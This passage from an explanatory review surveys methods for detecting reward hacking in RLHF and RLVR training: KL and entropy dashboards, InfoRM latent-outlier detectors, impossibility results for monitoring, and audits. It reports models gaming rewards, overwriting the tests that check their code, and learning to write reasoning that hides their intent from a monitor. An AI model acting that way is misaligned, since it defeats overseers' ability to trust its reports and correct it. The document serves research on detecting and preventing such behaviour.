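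For the shop's policy, the same calculation gives a spread of 0.8 √(q(1 − q)) on the billing question, where q is the share of apologies. The spread starts at 0.08, rises to 0.40 when half the responses are apologies, and then falls to zero. It would have risen and fallen in the same way if the responses that scored 1.8 had been the good ones.

There is a general reason for this. For the ideal policy at a given penalty β, on a single prompt, differentiating the closed-form solution gives

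d E[r] / d(1/β) = Var(r).

As the KL penalty weakens, the expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards. Along this path, the variance is therefore the slope of the reward curve, and it shrinks toward zero as the curve flattens. It can help a developer anticipate a plateau, but it can't add evidence about the cause.

PPO often samples only one response per prompt, so the spread of scores across a batch includes arbitrary offsets between prompts. These offsets remain even after every response has become the same apology. A developer can remove them by sampling several responses to each of a few fixed prompts and measuring the spread within each prompt. It may also help to check the highest scores, because Zheng and colleagues saw a long tail, and a few extreme scores can widen the spread when repetition would be expected to narrow it.

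### Critic loss and gradient norm

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, report a quite different failure from their attempts to tune PPO on the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA. The policy would suddenly refuse to answer or stop mid-sentence, and both average response length and reward fell. Looking back through several logs, they found that the critic loss had risen sharply before the collapse or at the same time.

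Larger, smaller and changing learning rates for the critic had little effect. Restarting from a checkpoint three iterations before the failure, with a fresh critic, let the policy reach a much higher reward, though it usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations. The refusals were a breakdown in training rather than an exploit, because the reward model gave them low scores. The reward curve alone shows this breakdown. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, where the policy did exploit the reward model, the training losses converged as they should.

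That difference makes sense, because any unexpected reward raises the critic loss, whether the policy has broken down or has just started producing something that scores well. When the shop's first apologies score 1.8 instead of the predicted 1.0, the squared error is 0.64, and it shrinks as the critic learns to predict the higher reward. The loss would rise and fall in the same way if the policy suddenly started giving better explanations.

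The gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch pushes on the policy's parameters, can stay normal while the policy gets worse. Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of one. Kutalev and Markoff found that this made their training more stable, but once the score stopped rising, the remaining advantages were small and mostly noise, and rescaling made them as large as the useful ones had been. The gradient kept its usual size while its direction became chaotic, and the policy slowly got worse.

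Training during a plateau can therefore damage true quality even without an exploit, and in such a run the damage doesn't show in the reward or the gradient norm. Kutalev and Markoff recommend stopping, or lowering the learning rate, once the score has risen substantially and while the policy is still intact.

### What a current dashboard is good for

Verma combines most of these numbers into a routine. Verma writes that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. These signs appear in entropy, the reward and its spread, KL divergence, gradient norm and the rate of badly formatted output. Verma suggests intervening when entropy has stayed below 0.10 for about ten steps or KL divergence passes about 0.5, and advises developers to set these limits before the run starts and adjust them to their own models. The KL limit needs particular care because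 0.5 nats is large for a single token but very small for a whole response.

The advice comes from one practitioner's experience with small GPU budgets, using GRPO and related methods, with programs checking the answers. The chapter gives no count of the runs behind the range of 30 to 100 steps. The limits may not apply to PPO with a learned reward model, because PPO has a critic that can fail and the reward model's scores have no natural ceiling such as "all tests passed".

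Verma's catalogue of failures also shows which ones the lead time applies to:

| Failure | Reward | Other logged numbers | Quality | Usual steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Spread falls to zero | Entropy falls below 0.05, KL divergence spikes | Responses become identical | 20–50 |
| Repetition | Flat or rising | KL divergence rises | Nonsense or loops | 50–150 |
| Padding | Rising | Median length rises | Correctness levels off | 100–200 |
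| Drift from the reference model | Rising | KL divergence rises without limit | Held-out score falls | 100–300 |

In the last three rows, the reward may never break, so a warning may have no later event to precede. A successful run can also combine rising reward with rising KL divergence. For these failures, Verma relies on a held-out measure of quality separate from the reward, and mentions one run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The dashboard is most useful when training is about to collapse, and for hacking it mainly helps a developer decide when an audit is worth paying for.

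### What KL divergence counts

KL divergence is a better candidate for a general alarm than length or entropy, because any change in the policy's output distribution raises it above zero. The increase is larger when the new behaviour was rarer before training. If the reference model produced some kind of response with probability q, and the policy now always produces that kind, with the same relative probabilities among its variants, the divergence is exactly ln(1/q).

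That formula doesn't include the score or the quality of the responses. The shop's policy drifted 4.6 nats because apologies started at 1% of responses. If they had started at 20%, it would have drifted only 1.6 nats. An exploit that the reference model already used fairly often therefore raises the KL curve less than a useful skill that the reference model rarely showed. The logged figure is also an average over prompts. If the assistant apologised only on billing questions, and those made up 2% of the batch, the apologies would add about 0.09 nats.

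The KL divergence also depends mathematically on length and entropy. It is a sum over tokens, so at a constant 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token response contributes 2 nats and a 230-token response contributes 4.6. It also equals the average of −log π_ref over the policy's responses, minus the policy's entropy. A fall in entropy therefore raises the divergence, unless the text also becomes more typical of the reference model. When length, entropy and KL divergence all cross their limits together, a single change may be responsible for all three.

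### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The main theoretical objection to KL divergence is that it can stay tiny while the proxy reward grows without bound. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this can happen when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then get arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true quality than the reference model, and a KL penalty does not rule them out.

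A short construction shows why. Write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. Assume that, over the reference model's responses, X averages zero and is independent of V. Let q_t be the probability that X exceeds some high threshold t. Now build a policy that usually responds as the reference model does, but with a small probability w draws only from responses whose error exceeds t. Because those responses have an average error above t,

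gain in proxy reward > w t,

and because KL divergence is convex,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ w ln(1/q_t).

Setting w = G/t gives a gain of at least G and bounds the divergence by G ln(1/q_t)/t. With a heavy tail, suitable high thresholds bring ln(1/q_t)/t arbitrarily close to zero, so the divergence can shrink towards zero while the gain remains at least G. True quality does not change, because the responses with extreme errors are no better or worse on average than the rest.

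Suppose q_t, the probability that the reference policy's output scores above t on the proxy reward, is 1/t³ for large t, and fine-tuning raises that probability to w. With t = 1,000 and w = 1%, the policy's average proxy reward rises by more than 10 points with a KL divergence of at most 0.21 nats from the reference policy. With t = 1,000,000 and w = 0.01%, it rises by more than 100 points with a KL divergence of at most 0.004 nats. If the reference policy's scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, no policy could gain more than about 0.64 points with a KL divergence of 0.21 nats.

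The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that PPO finds them. In the first example, the reference model produces the crucial responses once in a billion samples, so PPO would probably never see one. With a cap on length, a real reward model also has a highest possible score, so the gain can't be unbounded. The practical worry is that the tail might stay heavy over the scores that training can reach. Such a policy would be easy to spot in a list of the highest scores even though the KL curve had hardly moved, because one response in a hundred would score about a thousand points too high.

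To check whether existing reward models meet the condition, Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimisation method to measure the tails of the scores. The results were consistent with light-tailed error. The long tail in Zheng and colleagues' runs doesn't contradict this, because it appeared in the scores of a policy that training had already changed, whereas the theorem concerns the reference model's responses. Kwa and colleagues still expect that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world applications.

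For light-tailed errors, they prove that the best policies reach arbitrarily high true quality as the KL penalty weakens. A guarantee of this kind needs some assumption about how errors relate to quality, such as independence. The shop's reward model breaks that assumption because it overrates useless responses. Its errors are bounded, so they have no heavy tail, yet weakening the penalty only makes the assistant apologise more often.

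## The view that the models' internal activations give a better warning

Length, entropy and KL divergence all describe the policy's output. Other researchers look inside the networks. A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and the last layer then condenses them into a score. An empty apology and an excellent explanation could both score 1.8 with quite different activations. On this view, a developer could find evidence of an exploit in the activations even when it is lost from the score.

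In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a detector of this kind, along with a new type of reward model to support it. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) replaced the detector with a statistical test and tried it on more models. Both papers use PPO with learned reward models.

### A reward model that discards detail

InfoRM puts a short list of numbers, 128 or 256 of them in the 2025 experiments, between the language model and the score. Let X be the responses a labeller compared, S this *latent representation* of them, and Y the labeller's choice. Training aims to maximise

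I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours a representation that predicts the choice. The second charges for anything else the representation reveals about the responses. The price β is unrelated to the one in PPO's KL penalty.

Mutual information is too hard to compute for text, so InfoRM maximises a lower bound instead. An encoder gives each response a mean and a spread for every latent number and draws a random point s from that distribution. A small network g then computes the score from s. For a chosen response w and a rejected response l, the objective is

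log σ(g(s_w) − g(s_l)) − β [KL(p(S | w) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(p(S | l) ‖ N(0, I))].

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The KL terms are zero only if the encoder outputs the same standard normal distribution for every response. Encoding any detail about a response therefore adds a penalty, so it helps the overall objective only if it improves the predictions.

Suppose the word "sorry" predicts the shop's labels only because polite responses tend to contain it. If the encoder already represents politeness, the word adds no information about the labels and the encoder can drop it. But if the word itself swayed the labellers, the objective favours keeping it because it helps predict their choices, even if it was a bad reason to prefer a response.

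The compression seems to reduce accuracy very little. With Llama2-7B, InfoRM predicted 73.7% of choices on helpfulness test data, compared with 73.6% for a standard reward model. On RewardBench, a benchmark from outside the training data, InfoRM scored 68.7% and the standard model 64.9%.

### Clusters far from the reference responses

The KL terms pack ordinary responses into a compact region of the latent space, and Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses tended to fall outside it. One reason to expect this is that the score depends only on the latent representation s, so a policy can't score far above all the reference model's responses without moving s away from where those responses lie.

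The 2024 detector, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), groups the policy's responses into clusters in the latent space. For each cluster C_i, it takes the distance d_i from the cluster's centre to the nearest response from the reference model. The index is

CSI = Σ_i |C_i| d_i,

where |C_i| is the number of responses in the cluster. If 900 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 and another 100 form one at a distance of 5, the index is 90 + 500 = 590.

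Miao and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Llama 2, against a standard reward model and used a separate InfoRM to compute the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). CSI rose suddenly between steps 600 and 700 and then stayed high, but the proxy reward did not show this pattern. On prompts from sixteen datasets, abrupt changes in CSI also coincided with the appearance of outliers.

InfoRM calls its detection of reward hacking with the Cluster Separation Index (CSI) timely and accurate. CSI rises when outliers appear in the reward model's latent space, but this agreement in timing is weak evidence because CSI is itself a measure of those outliers. The paper also acknowledges that the index lags somewhat and requires running the models on test prompts.

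### Testing each response

The 2025 detector compares each response with the whole distribution of reference responses. Let μ be the mean of their latent representations and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how widely they spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a response is

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

This measures distance relative to the spread of the reference responses. If their standard deviation is 2 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a shift of 1 counts as 0.5 along the first and 10 along the second.

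If the reference representations follow a normal distribution in k dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. Miao and colleagues use this to compute the probability that a reference response would lie at least as far out as a given response, and they call the given response an outlier if that probability is below a threshold such as 0.01. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses that are outliers. In 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 for reference responses, and the cut-off for a threshold of 0.01 is about 168.

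The procedure takes the same number of responses, N, from the reference model and the policy. N needs to be large because a covariance matrix in 128 dimensions has 8,256 distinct entries to estimate. Even with perfectly normally distributed data, estimating the mean and covariance from 1,000 reference responses would make the test flag about 14% of new reference responses instead of 1%. With 10,000, it would flag about 1.4%. A developer can check for this by computing MOP on new reference responses and using the result as the baseline.

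### What the detector finds

Miao and colleagues tested the idea on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using GPT-4 to label the trained policies' responses as hacked or not. With all four models, hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than other responses from the same policy. This is the strongest evidence for the view, since a general drift of the policy would have moved both groups. In runs against a standard reward model, MOP was low at first and then rose sharply, and the policies' win rates fell late in training.

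The instructions to GPT-4 defined hacking as severe repetition, needless caution or straying far from the question. One of the paper's examples is an answer about soil for cacti that goes on to explain how to move a succulent outdoors. A fluent answer that stays on topic but invents a fact meets none of these criteria. The experiments therefore link outliers to conspicuous failures, but provide little evidence about exploits that look like ordinary good answers.

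The method also depends on having an InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model's activations were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. The choice of distance measure matters too. For Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm prompts, hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, even in InfoRM's latent space. CSI uses Euclidean distance, but measures it from a cluster's centre to the nearest reference response.

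### Using the signal to stop

Miao and colleagues used MOP to decide when to stop PPO training of Llama2-7B against a standard reward model. GPT-4 then compared the model's responses to AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful prompts before and after training. Early stopping gave a substantially higher win rate than the full standard run, and a higher win rate than a run with a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues attribute the second result to the KL penalty restricting what the policy can learn.

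Those prompts were hard for the KL-penalised policy. In a separate experiment on Llama2-7B, a policy trained with InfoRM won 64.4% of its comparisons with the KL-penalised policy on Anthropic-Helpful and lost 9.9%. On Anthropic-Harmless, it won 34.9% and lost 28.4%. An early-stopped policy might therefore have had a smaller advantage on harmful requests. The standard run also got worse late in training, so stopping at a fixed earlier step might have helped too.

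MOP also helped in choosing settings. It rose sharply late in training when β in InfoRM's objective was below 0.1, but not at 0.1 or above. Win rates judged by GPT-4 were best at 0.1, so a developer using MOP would have made the same choice without a judge.

### Signals inside the policy

The policy's own activations may change as well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a signal called energy loss, which Miao and others proposed in 2025. It uses the sum of the absolute values of the activations in the policy's final layer. As hacking sets in, this sum drops steeply compared with the reference model's. The proposed explanation is that a large drop limits how much the response can depend on the prompt, which suggests that the policy has switched to a template.

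Energy loss needs no extra network and adds little computation. The survey lists it as a test for policies that ignore their input, as the shop's empty apologies do. An invented refund date that fits the customer's question would depend on the prompt as much as a correct one, so energy loss would be less likely to reveal it.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang and colleagues compared the policy's activations for pairs of responses. Pairs with the same preference label had more similar activations than pairs with different labels, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Pairs with more similar deep activations also received more similar scores from the reward model. The activations therefore contain information about both human preferences and the reward model's scores, including any errors in those scores.

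Huang and colleagues use this information to update the reward model during training, not to raise an alarm. They feed the policy's activations into the reward model's scoring layers and retrain those layers after each policy update. With RLOO, the method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0% over plain RLOO. But the retraining uses no new human labels. Instead, it treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. At the shop, it would treat the apology as the preferred response and could reinforce the original mistake.

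### Unusual responses and bad responses

An outlier is unusual, but not necessarily wrong. Miao and colleagues' own theory supports this distinction. They assume that the true reward is a linear function θᵀh(x) of latent features h(x), and that the comparisons narrow θ down to a region around an estimate θ̂. When the features average zero over reference responses, the lowest reward that a response could have is

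θ̂ᵀh(x) − c D(x),

where D(x) is its Mahalanobis distance and c depends on the size of the region. By the same calculation, the highest possible reward is θ̂ᵀh(x) + c D(x). A large distance means that the comparisons say little about the response, which could be much better than its score as well as much worse.

The shop's apologies made up 1% of the reference model's responses. Suppose they lie far from the explanations in a 128-dimensional latent space but vary among themselves about as much as the explanations do. If the reference sample includes the apologies, they widen its estimated spread, so their average D² can exceed 128 by at most (1 − q)/q, where q is their share of the sample. With q = 1%, their average D² can reach about 227, well above the cut-off of 168. MOP could therefore rise from about 2% to nearly 100% as apologies replaced the explanations. It would rise just as much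 if the rare responses had been the only clear explanations, and a developer who stopped the run would lose the improvement.

If apologies had started at 5%, their average D² would be at most about 147, and MOP would miss most of them. CSI could miss them even at 1%, because a sample of 500 reference responses would contain about five apologies, so the new cluster would probably be close to a reference response.

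The latent distance still has an advantage over KL divergence, because it should ignore changes that don't affect preferences. A detector could also learn directly which unusual responses are bad. Wang and colleagues describe Adversarial Reward Auditing, in which an extra network learns to separate exploits from genuine responses using the reward model's activations. Such a detector needs examples of exploits to learn from, and may not recognise new kinds.

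### When training acts on the signal

Wang and colleagues warn that developers often use training-time signals as stopping rules or as penalties, and that optimisation pressure can then make the signals unreliable. The pressure is much more direct with a penalty. The 2025 paper proposes one, under which PPO maximises

r(x, y) − γ D(s),

where γ sets the strength. This rewards the policy for reducing the distance by any means. It can give up an exploit, or it can switch to one whose responses lie near the centre of the reference distribution. Training therefore favours the exploits that the detector misses.

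A stopping rule doesn't reward the policy for evading detection, because the signal doesn't affect the updates before the run ends. In the early-stopping experiment, InfoRM did not supply the training reward.

A stopping rule can still let hacked runs through. Suppose MOP misses one hacked run in ten and never raises an alarm on a clean run. If half of all runs involve hacking, 9% of the runs that pass will be hacked, and that share rises to 66% if 95% of all runs involve hacking. Repeating the same run doesn't change the miss rate, but a developer who keeps changing the prompts or the reward model until MOP stays low may select a setup that produces undetectable exploits.

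The survey cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the reasoning that models wrote during coding tasks. The monitor detected reward hacking well, but once training penalised what it caught, models kept hacking and learned to write reasoning that hid their intent. Activations are harder to disguise than written reasoning, but a reward model computes its activations from the policy's text, so the policy can change them by writing differently.

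The distance penalty had better results in Miao and colleagues' experiments. When they added it to InfoRM on Llama2-7B, the resulting policy won 39.2% of GPT-4's comparisons with the unpenalised version on Anthropic-Harmless and lost 16.3%. On AlpacaFarm, it won 28.6% and lost 27.6%. By GPT-4's judgement, the penalty did not push this policy into worse exploits. Miao and colleagues also cite the penalised runs' low MOP as confirmation that the penalty works, but training had directly reduced the distance used to calculate MOP. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence because they were not part of the training objective.

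## The view that only outside evidence can show errors the reward model accepts

Some researchers argue that only outside evidence, such as GPT-4's comparisons, can reveal errors the reward model accepts, no matter how much a developer logs.

Suppose the shop's assistant learns to tell each customer the date on which her bank will release the hold. The reward model scores these responses 1.8, because the labellers liked precise answers and never checked the dates. The dates could all be right, or 40% of them could be wrong because some banks take longer. The responses and their scores would be the same in both cases.

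If PPO runs in both worlds with the same random seed, the same prompts come up, the policy writes the same responses, and the reward model gives them the same scores. The advantages, the updates and the policy that writes the next batch are therefore the same too. Proxy reward, KL divergence, length, entropy and critic loss match at every step. The activations also match, because the networks compute them from the same text. A detector that raises an alarm in the second world therefore also raises it in the first, where nothing is wrong.

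The wrong dates are *accepted errors*, bad responses that the reward model or verifier scores as good. Empty apologies are accepted errors too, but anyone who reads one can see that it explains nothing, whereas a wrong date looks just like a right one.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, calls a failure of measurement *structural* if no function of the available signals could reveal the problem, and *incidental* if one could but nobody has set it up. Padding is an incidental problem for an operator who never plots response length, while the wrong dates are a structural problem. Bajaj's own structural example is a bug in the GRPO code of TRL, an open-source training library. The loss fell normally while the gradients were wrong, and nobody noticed the bug until a contributor compared the code with a published specification.

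### Correctness rules that fit the same verdicts

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a general version of the two-worlds argument. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automated check, the *verifier*, takes the place of the learned reward model. For a prompt x and a response y, the verifier returns R(x, y) = 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. Let c(x, y) be 1 if the response is actually correct and 0 otherwise. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier has no false negatives, meaning that it accepts every correct response:

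c(x, y) ≤ R(x, y) for all x and y.

An accepted error is then a response with R = 1 and c = 0.

Their training record also includes the policy's parameters and anything one can compute from the logged data. They defined it this broadly so that the limits they prove don't come from incomplete logging.

The whole record doesn't determine c. Any rule c′ with c′ ≤ R remains possible, and Moya and colleagues call these rules the *compatible* correctness assignments. They all count rejected responses as wrong and differ only on accepted ones. If the verifier accepts ten possible responses to a question, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 compatible assignments for that question, ranging from all ten being correct to none being correct.

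### Three impossibility results

Proposition 4.1 compares the assignment c = R, under which every accepted response is correct, with any compatible c₁ under which the policy sometimes produces accepted errors. The training record has the same probability distribution under both, so a monitor that uses only the record raises an alarm equally often. If it catches 90% of the runs with errors, it also raises a false alarm in 90% of the runs without them.

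The proof is an induction over training steps. Both runs start from the same policy, and we fix all the random choices. If the records agree up to step n, both runs draw the same prompt and sample the same response. The verifier returns the same verdict, because it doesn't use c. Both runs make the same update, so the records also agree up to step n + 1. Averaging over the random choices gives the result.

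Proposition 4.2 is about identification, and it holds even if the monitor knows that the run contains errors. Take a compatible c₁ under which the policy produces both correct responses and accepted errors, and define

c₂ = R − c₁.

The assignment c₂ swaps correct responses and errors among the accepted responses. It is also compatible with the verifier and leads to the same record. Any label a monitor gives an accepted response is right under one assignment and wrong under the other, so the monitor's chance of error is at least one half under one of them.

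A developer might not need to know which responses are wrong, if some change to training made errors rarer at no cost to correct responses. Proposition 4.3 rules out a guarantee of this too. Let p_G be the probability that the policy gives a correct response, and p_H the probability of an accepted error. Moya and colleagues treat training as gradient ascent with infinitely small steps and let a controller add any correction u that it can compute from the record:

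dθ/dt = ∇(p_G + p_H) + u(t),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. *Selective control* means that p_H falls while p_G does not fall, for as long as there are errors left. Replacing c₁ with c₂ exchanges p_G and p_H but leaves the record unchanged, so the controller applies the same correction. That correction would have to lower p_H without lowering p_G, and also lower p_G without lowering p_H. No correction does both, so no controller can guarantee selective control under every compatible assignment.

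The KL penalty is a controller of this kind. It limits how far the error rate can move from its value under the reference model,

|p_H − p_H,ref| ≤ √(KL/2),

but the limit is the same in both directions. At 0.02 nats, the error rate can rise or fall by at most 10 percentage points. From 2 nats upwards the bound excludes nothing, and the shop's policy drifted 4.6. Moya and colleagues also describe a case in which a related penalty does harm. It keeps the relative probability of two accepted responses close to the reference model's, so if the policy has already learned to favour the correct one, the penalty pulls it back towards the error.

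### The same run under different rules

Moya and colleagues illustrate the results in a *contextual bandit*, a toy problem in which the policy picks a response to each prompt from a fixed list. Each of the eight prompts has 16 correct responses, 16 errors that the verifier accepts and 16 responses that it rejects. The policy is a small neural network. At the start, the verifier accepts two thirds of the policy's responses, and 30% of those are errors.

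The verifier accepted more and more responses as training went on. Moya and colleagues evaluated the same runs under three compatible assignments of correctness labels. Correctness rose when they counted every accepted response as correct and when they swapped the correct responses with the errors, but it eventually fell under the original labels.

In a simpler bandit, they penalized the size of the reward gradient, a method other researchers had proposed to counter reward hacking. The table gives the share of recorded times when errors became rarer without a loss of correct responses.

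| Weight of the penalty | Original labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | Over 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | Under 25% | 0% |

Increasing the penalty eventually helped under one set of labels and stopped helping under the other. It did not help under both at any recorded time.

A language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues shows how far acceptance and correctness can diverge. Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, had to replace six digits according to a rule, producing a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty. Averaged over five seeds, acceptance on test prompts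 rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, so someone who saw only the acceptance curve would think the run was almost perfect.

### From verifiers to learned reward models

These results are about verifiers that return 0 or 1, whereas PPO usually uses graded scores. The induction behind Proposition 4.1 still applies to them. It requires a fixed source of reward and a training procedure that depends only on the record and random choices, and PPO against a frozen reward model meets both conditions. So if two accounts of true quality are both possible given the reward model, no monitor of the training record can tell them apart.

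The paper doesn't establish which accounts are possible in that case. With a verifier, the condition c ≤ R determines which accounts are possible, and the swapped assignment c₂ always meets it. Graded scores have no such condition. Developers also fit the reward model to human comparisons, which contain information about quality, so an account on which the labellers nearly always preferred the worse response is implausible. Propositions 4.2 and 4.3 rely on the swap, so they don't apply to graded scores as stated.

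It might be enough to make a smaller swap, exchanging right and wrong only among responses that have equal scores and differ in something the labellers never checked, such as the release date. The comparisons would fit both accounts equally well. That would probably restore the two results for these responses, but Moya and colleagues don't prove it.

The assumption of no false negatives matters less here, because a verifier that sometimes rejects correct responses leaves more assignments open, including those used in the proofs. Changing the reward model has a larger effect. If the developer collects new comparisons during training and refits the reward model to them, the run includes new human judgements and can then differ between the two worlds.

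### What a knowledgeable reader brings

The best reply to this argument is that most compatible assignments are absurd. For example, one of the 1,024 for the billing question may count an empty apology as correct and a clear explanation as wrong. A developer who knows what good answers look like can discard most of the set, and may then learn a great deal from the record. Moya and colleagues accept this. They claim only that no method can give a guarantee across all compatible assignments, and they note that knowledge of the task can exclude the ones their proofs depend on.

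This explains why a jump in length or a collapse in entropy can be a useful warning. But the knowledge that makes it useful comes from outside the record. For a fixed reward model, every compatible assignment gives the record the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

P(c | record) = P(c).

Seeing the record doesn't make any of the assignments more or less plausible. It does show which responses the policy now gives.

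Suppose the shop's developer believes that 90% of template apologies and 5% of explanations are useless. When the log shows apologies growing from 1% to 99% of responses, her estimate of the useless share rises from about 6% to 89%. She got the change in behaviour from the log, but the 90% and 5% came from people who had judged such responses before. She has no such figures for release dates, so if she starts out thinking that anywhere from none to 40% of them could be wrong, she will have no reason to change that range after 10,000 steps.

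Even with a full transcript, general knowledge may not be enough to detect reward hacking. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a language model on detecting it in the work of AI agents. The model received the task, everything the agent had seen and done, and the outcome, but no evidence from the host machine of how the reward was produced. It was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacked runs and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate ones. The sample was small, but accuracy below that of a coin toss suggests that the transcripts led the model to wrong answers.

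### How many responses to audit

An audit supplies the outside evidence that the reward model lacks. In the shop example, someone has to phone the bank or wait to see when it releases the hold.

If a share f of the responses contains an exploit, and an auditor who always recognises it checks n responses at random, the chance of missing it altogether is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The number of audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one case is roughly 3/f:

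| Share of responses with the exploit | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Six phone calls would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart, which no amount of logging could do. The number of calls needed doesn't grow with the length of the run, provided the auditor samples from all the responses in question. But 59 clean audits only make it unlikely that an exploit affects 5% or more of responses, and a policy that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times would almost certainly pass them.

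Random sampling is inefficient when an exploit is confined to one topic. If the assistant answers every billing question with an empty apology, and billing questions make up 2% of prompts, the developer needs to audit 149 random responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such apology. Auditing a single billing response would reveal the exploit, so it makes sense to sample some responses from every topic. This helps only if the developer's list of topics separates the affected prompts from the rest.

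Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognise the exploit only half the time, the developer needs 119 audits instead of 59. False alarms are a bigger problem. An auditor who wrongly flags 5% of good responses will flag about three out of 59 in a clean run, and about six in a run where 5% of responses contain the exploit. Both counts vary too much by chance for the developer to tell the two runs apart reliably. Auditing the reference model's responses in the same way would at least provide a baseline.

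The arithmetic also holds only if the auditor's misses are independent. An auditor who judges release dates by how plausible they sound will miss plausible but wrong dates every time, so more audits won't help.

### Putting audits into the reward

Developers can also use audits to change the training itself. Moya and colleagues use the audited responses to estimate which direction of change in the policy's parameters would make accepted errors more common. They remove the part of this direction that would change the overall acceptance rate and subtract the rest from the update. Since the acceptance rate is p_G + p_H and the correction leaves its growth unchanged, any reduction in accepted errors is matched by an equal increase in correct responses.

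In the digit task, this reversed the result. Correctness reached 97.2% when every accepted response was audited and 95.2% when a random quarter were, which took an average of 72 audits per run instead of about 293. A cruder version that skipped the removal step did as well in the end (98.4% and 96.1%) but took longer. The conditions were favourable because a program supplied error-free labels and every accepted response had the same chance of being audited. The method offers no guarantee about kinds of responses that auditors never sample.

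Perfect labels can also fail to prevent hacking if the developer uses them only to discard bad samples. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports runs in which a model could overwrite the tests that checked its code. Screening with ground-truth labels removed every response that counted as a hack, yet hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. A response counted as a hack only if it overwrote the test and lacked a correct solution. Responses that overwrote the test but included a correct solution stayed in training, so the model kept learning to overwrite tests.

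Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, studied how often to audit when the reward comes from a learned model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, after supervised fine-tuning, with RLOO against a reward model built on the same base. The average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models served as the gold reward. Write z_p for the proxy score and z_g for the gold score, both in standard deviations. An unaudited response earned z_p. With probability p, the training code audited a response and paid instead

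z_g − F max(0, z_p − z_g − τ).

The audit replaced the proxy score with the gold score and added a penalty if the proxy score exceeded the gold score by more than a tolerance τ. The penalty's severity F was set so that p × F was always 1.

Suppose a response has a proxy score of 2.0 and a gold score of 0.5, and τ is 0.5. Its excess over the tolerance is 1.0. If the code audits 20% of responses, the fine is 5, and if it audits 2%, the fine is 50. The expected fine is 1 in both cases, so a simple economic model of deterrence would predict the same effect at both audit rates.

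After each 600-step run, two Gemma 4 models compared the policy's responses with those from before reinforcement learning. The last column gives the share of the proxy score gain that the gold score did not match.

| Responses audited | Severity F | Win rate | Unmatched share of proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
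| 5%, no fine | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| All (gold reward only) | – | 75.7% | −26% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. With the expected fine held constant, the win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of this to noise, since a few responses with very large fines dominate the updates in which they occur. More frequent audits also put more of the gold score into training, but the run without fines suggests that this explains only part of the gain.

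When 2% of responses were audited, the unmatched share fell by half while the win rate hardly changed. The gold score had become part of the reward, so its improvement was no longer independent evidence of quality. Wang, Du and colleagues used separate judges for this reason. A developer who trains on audit results also needs to keep some audits out of training.

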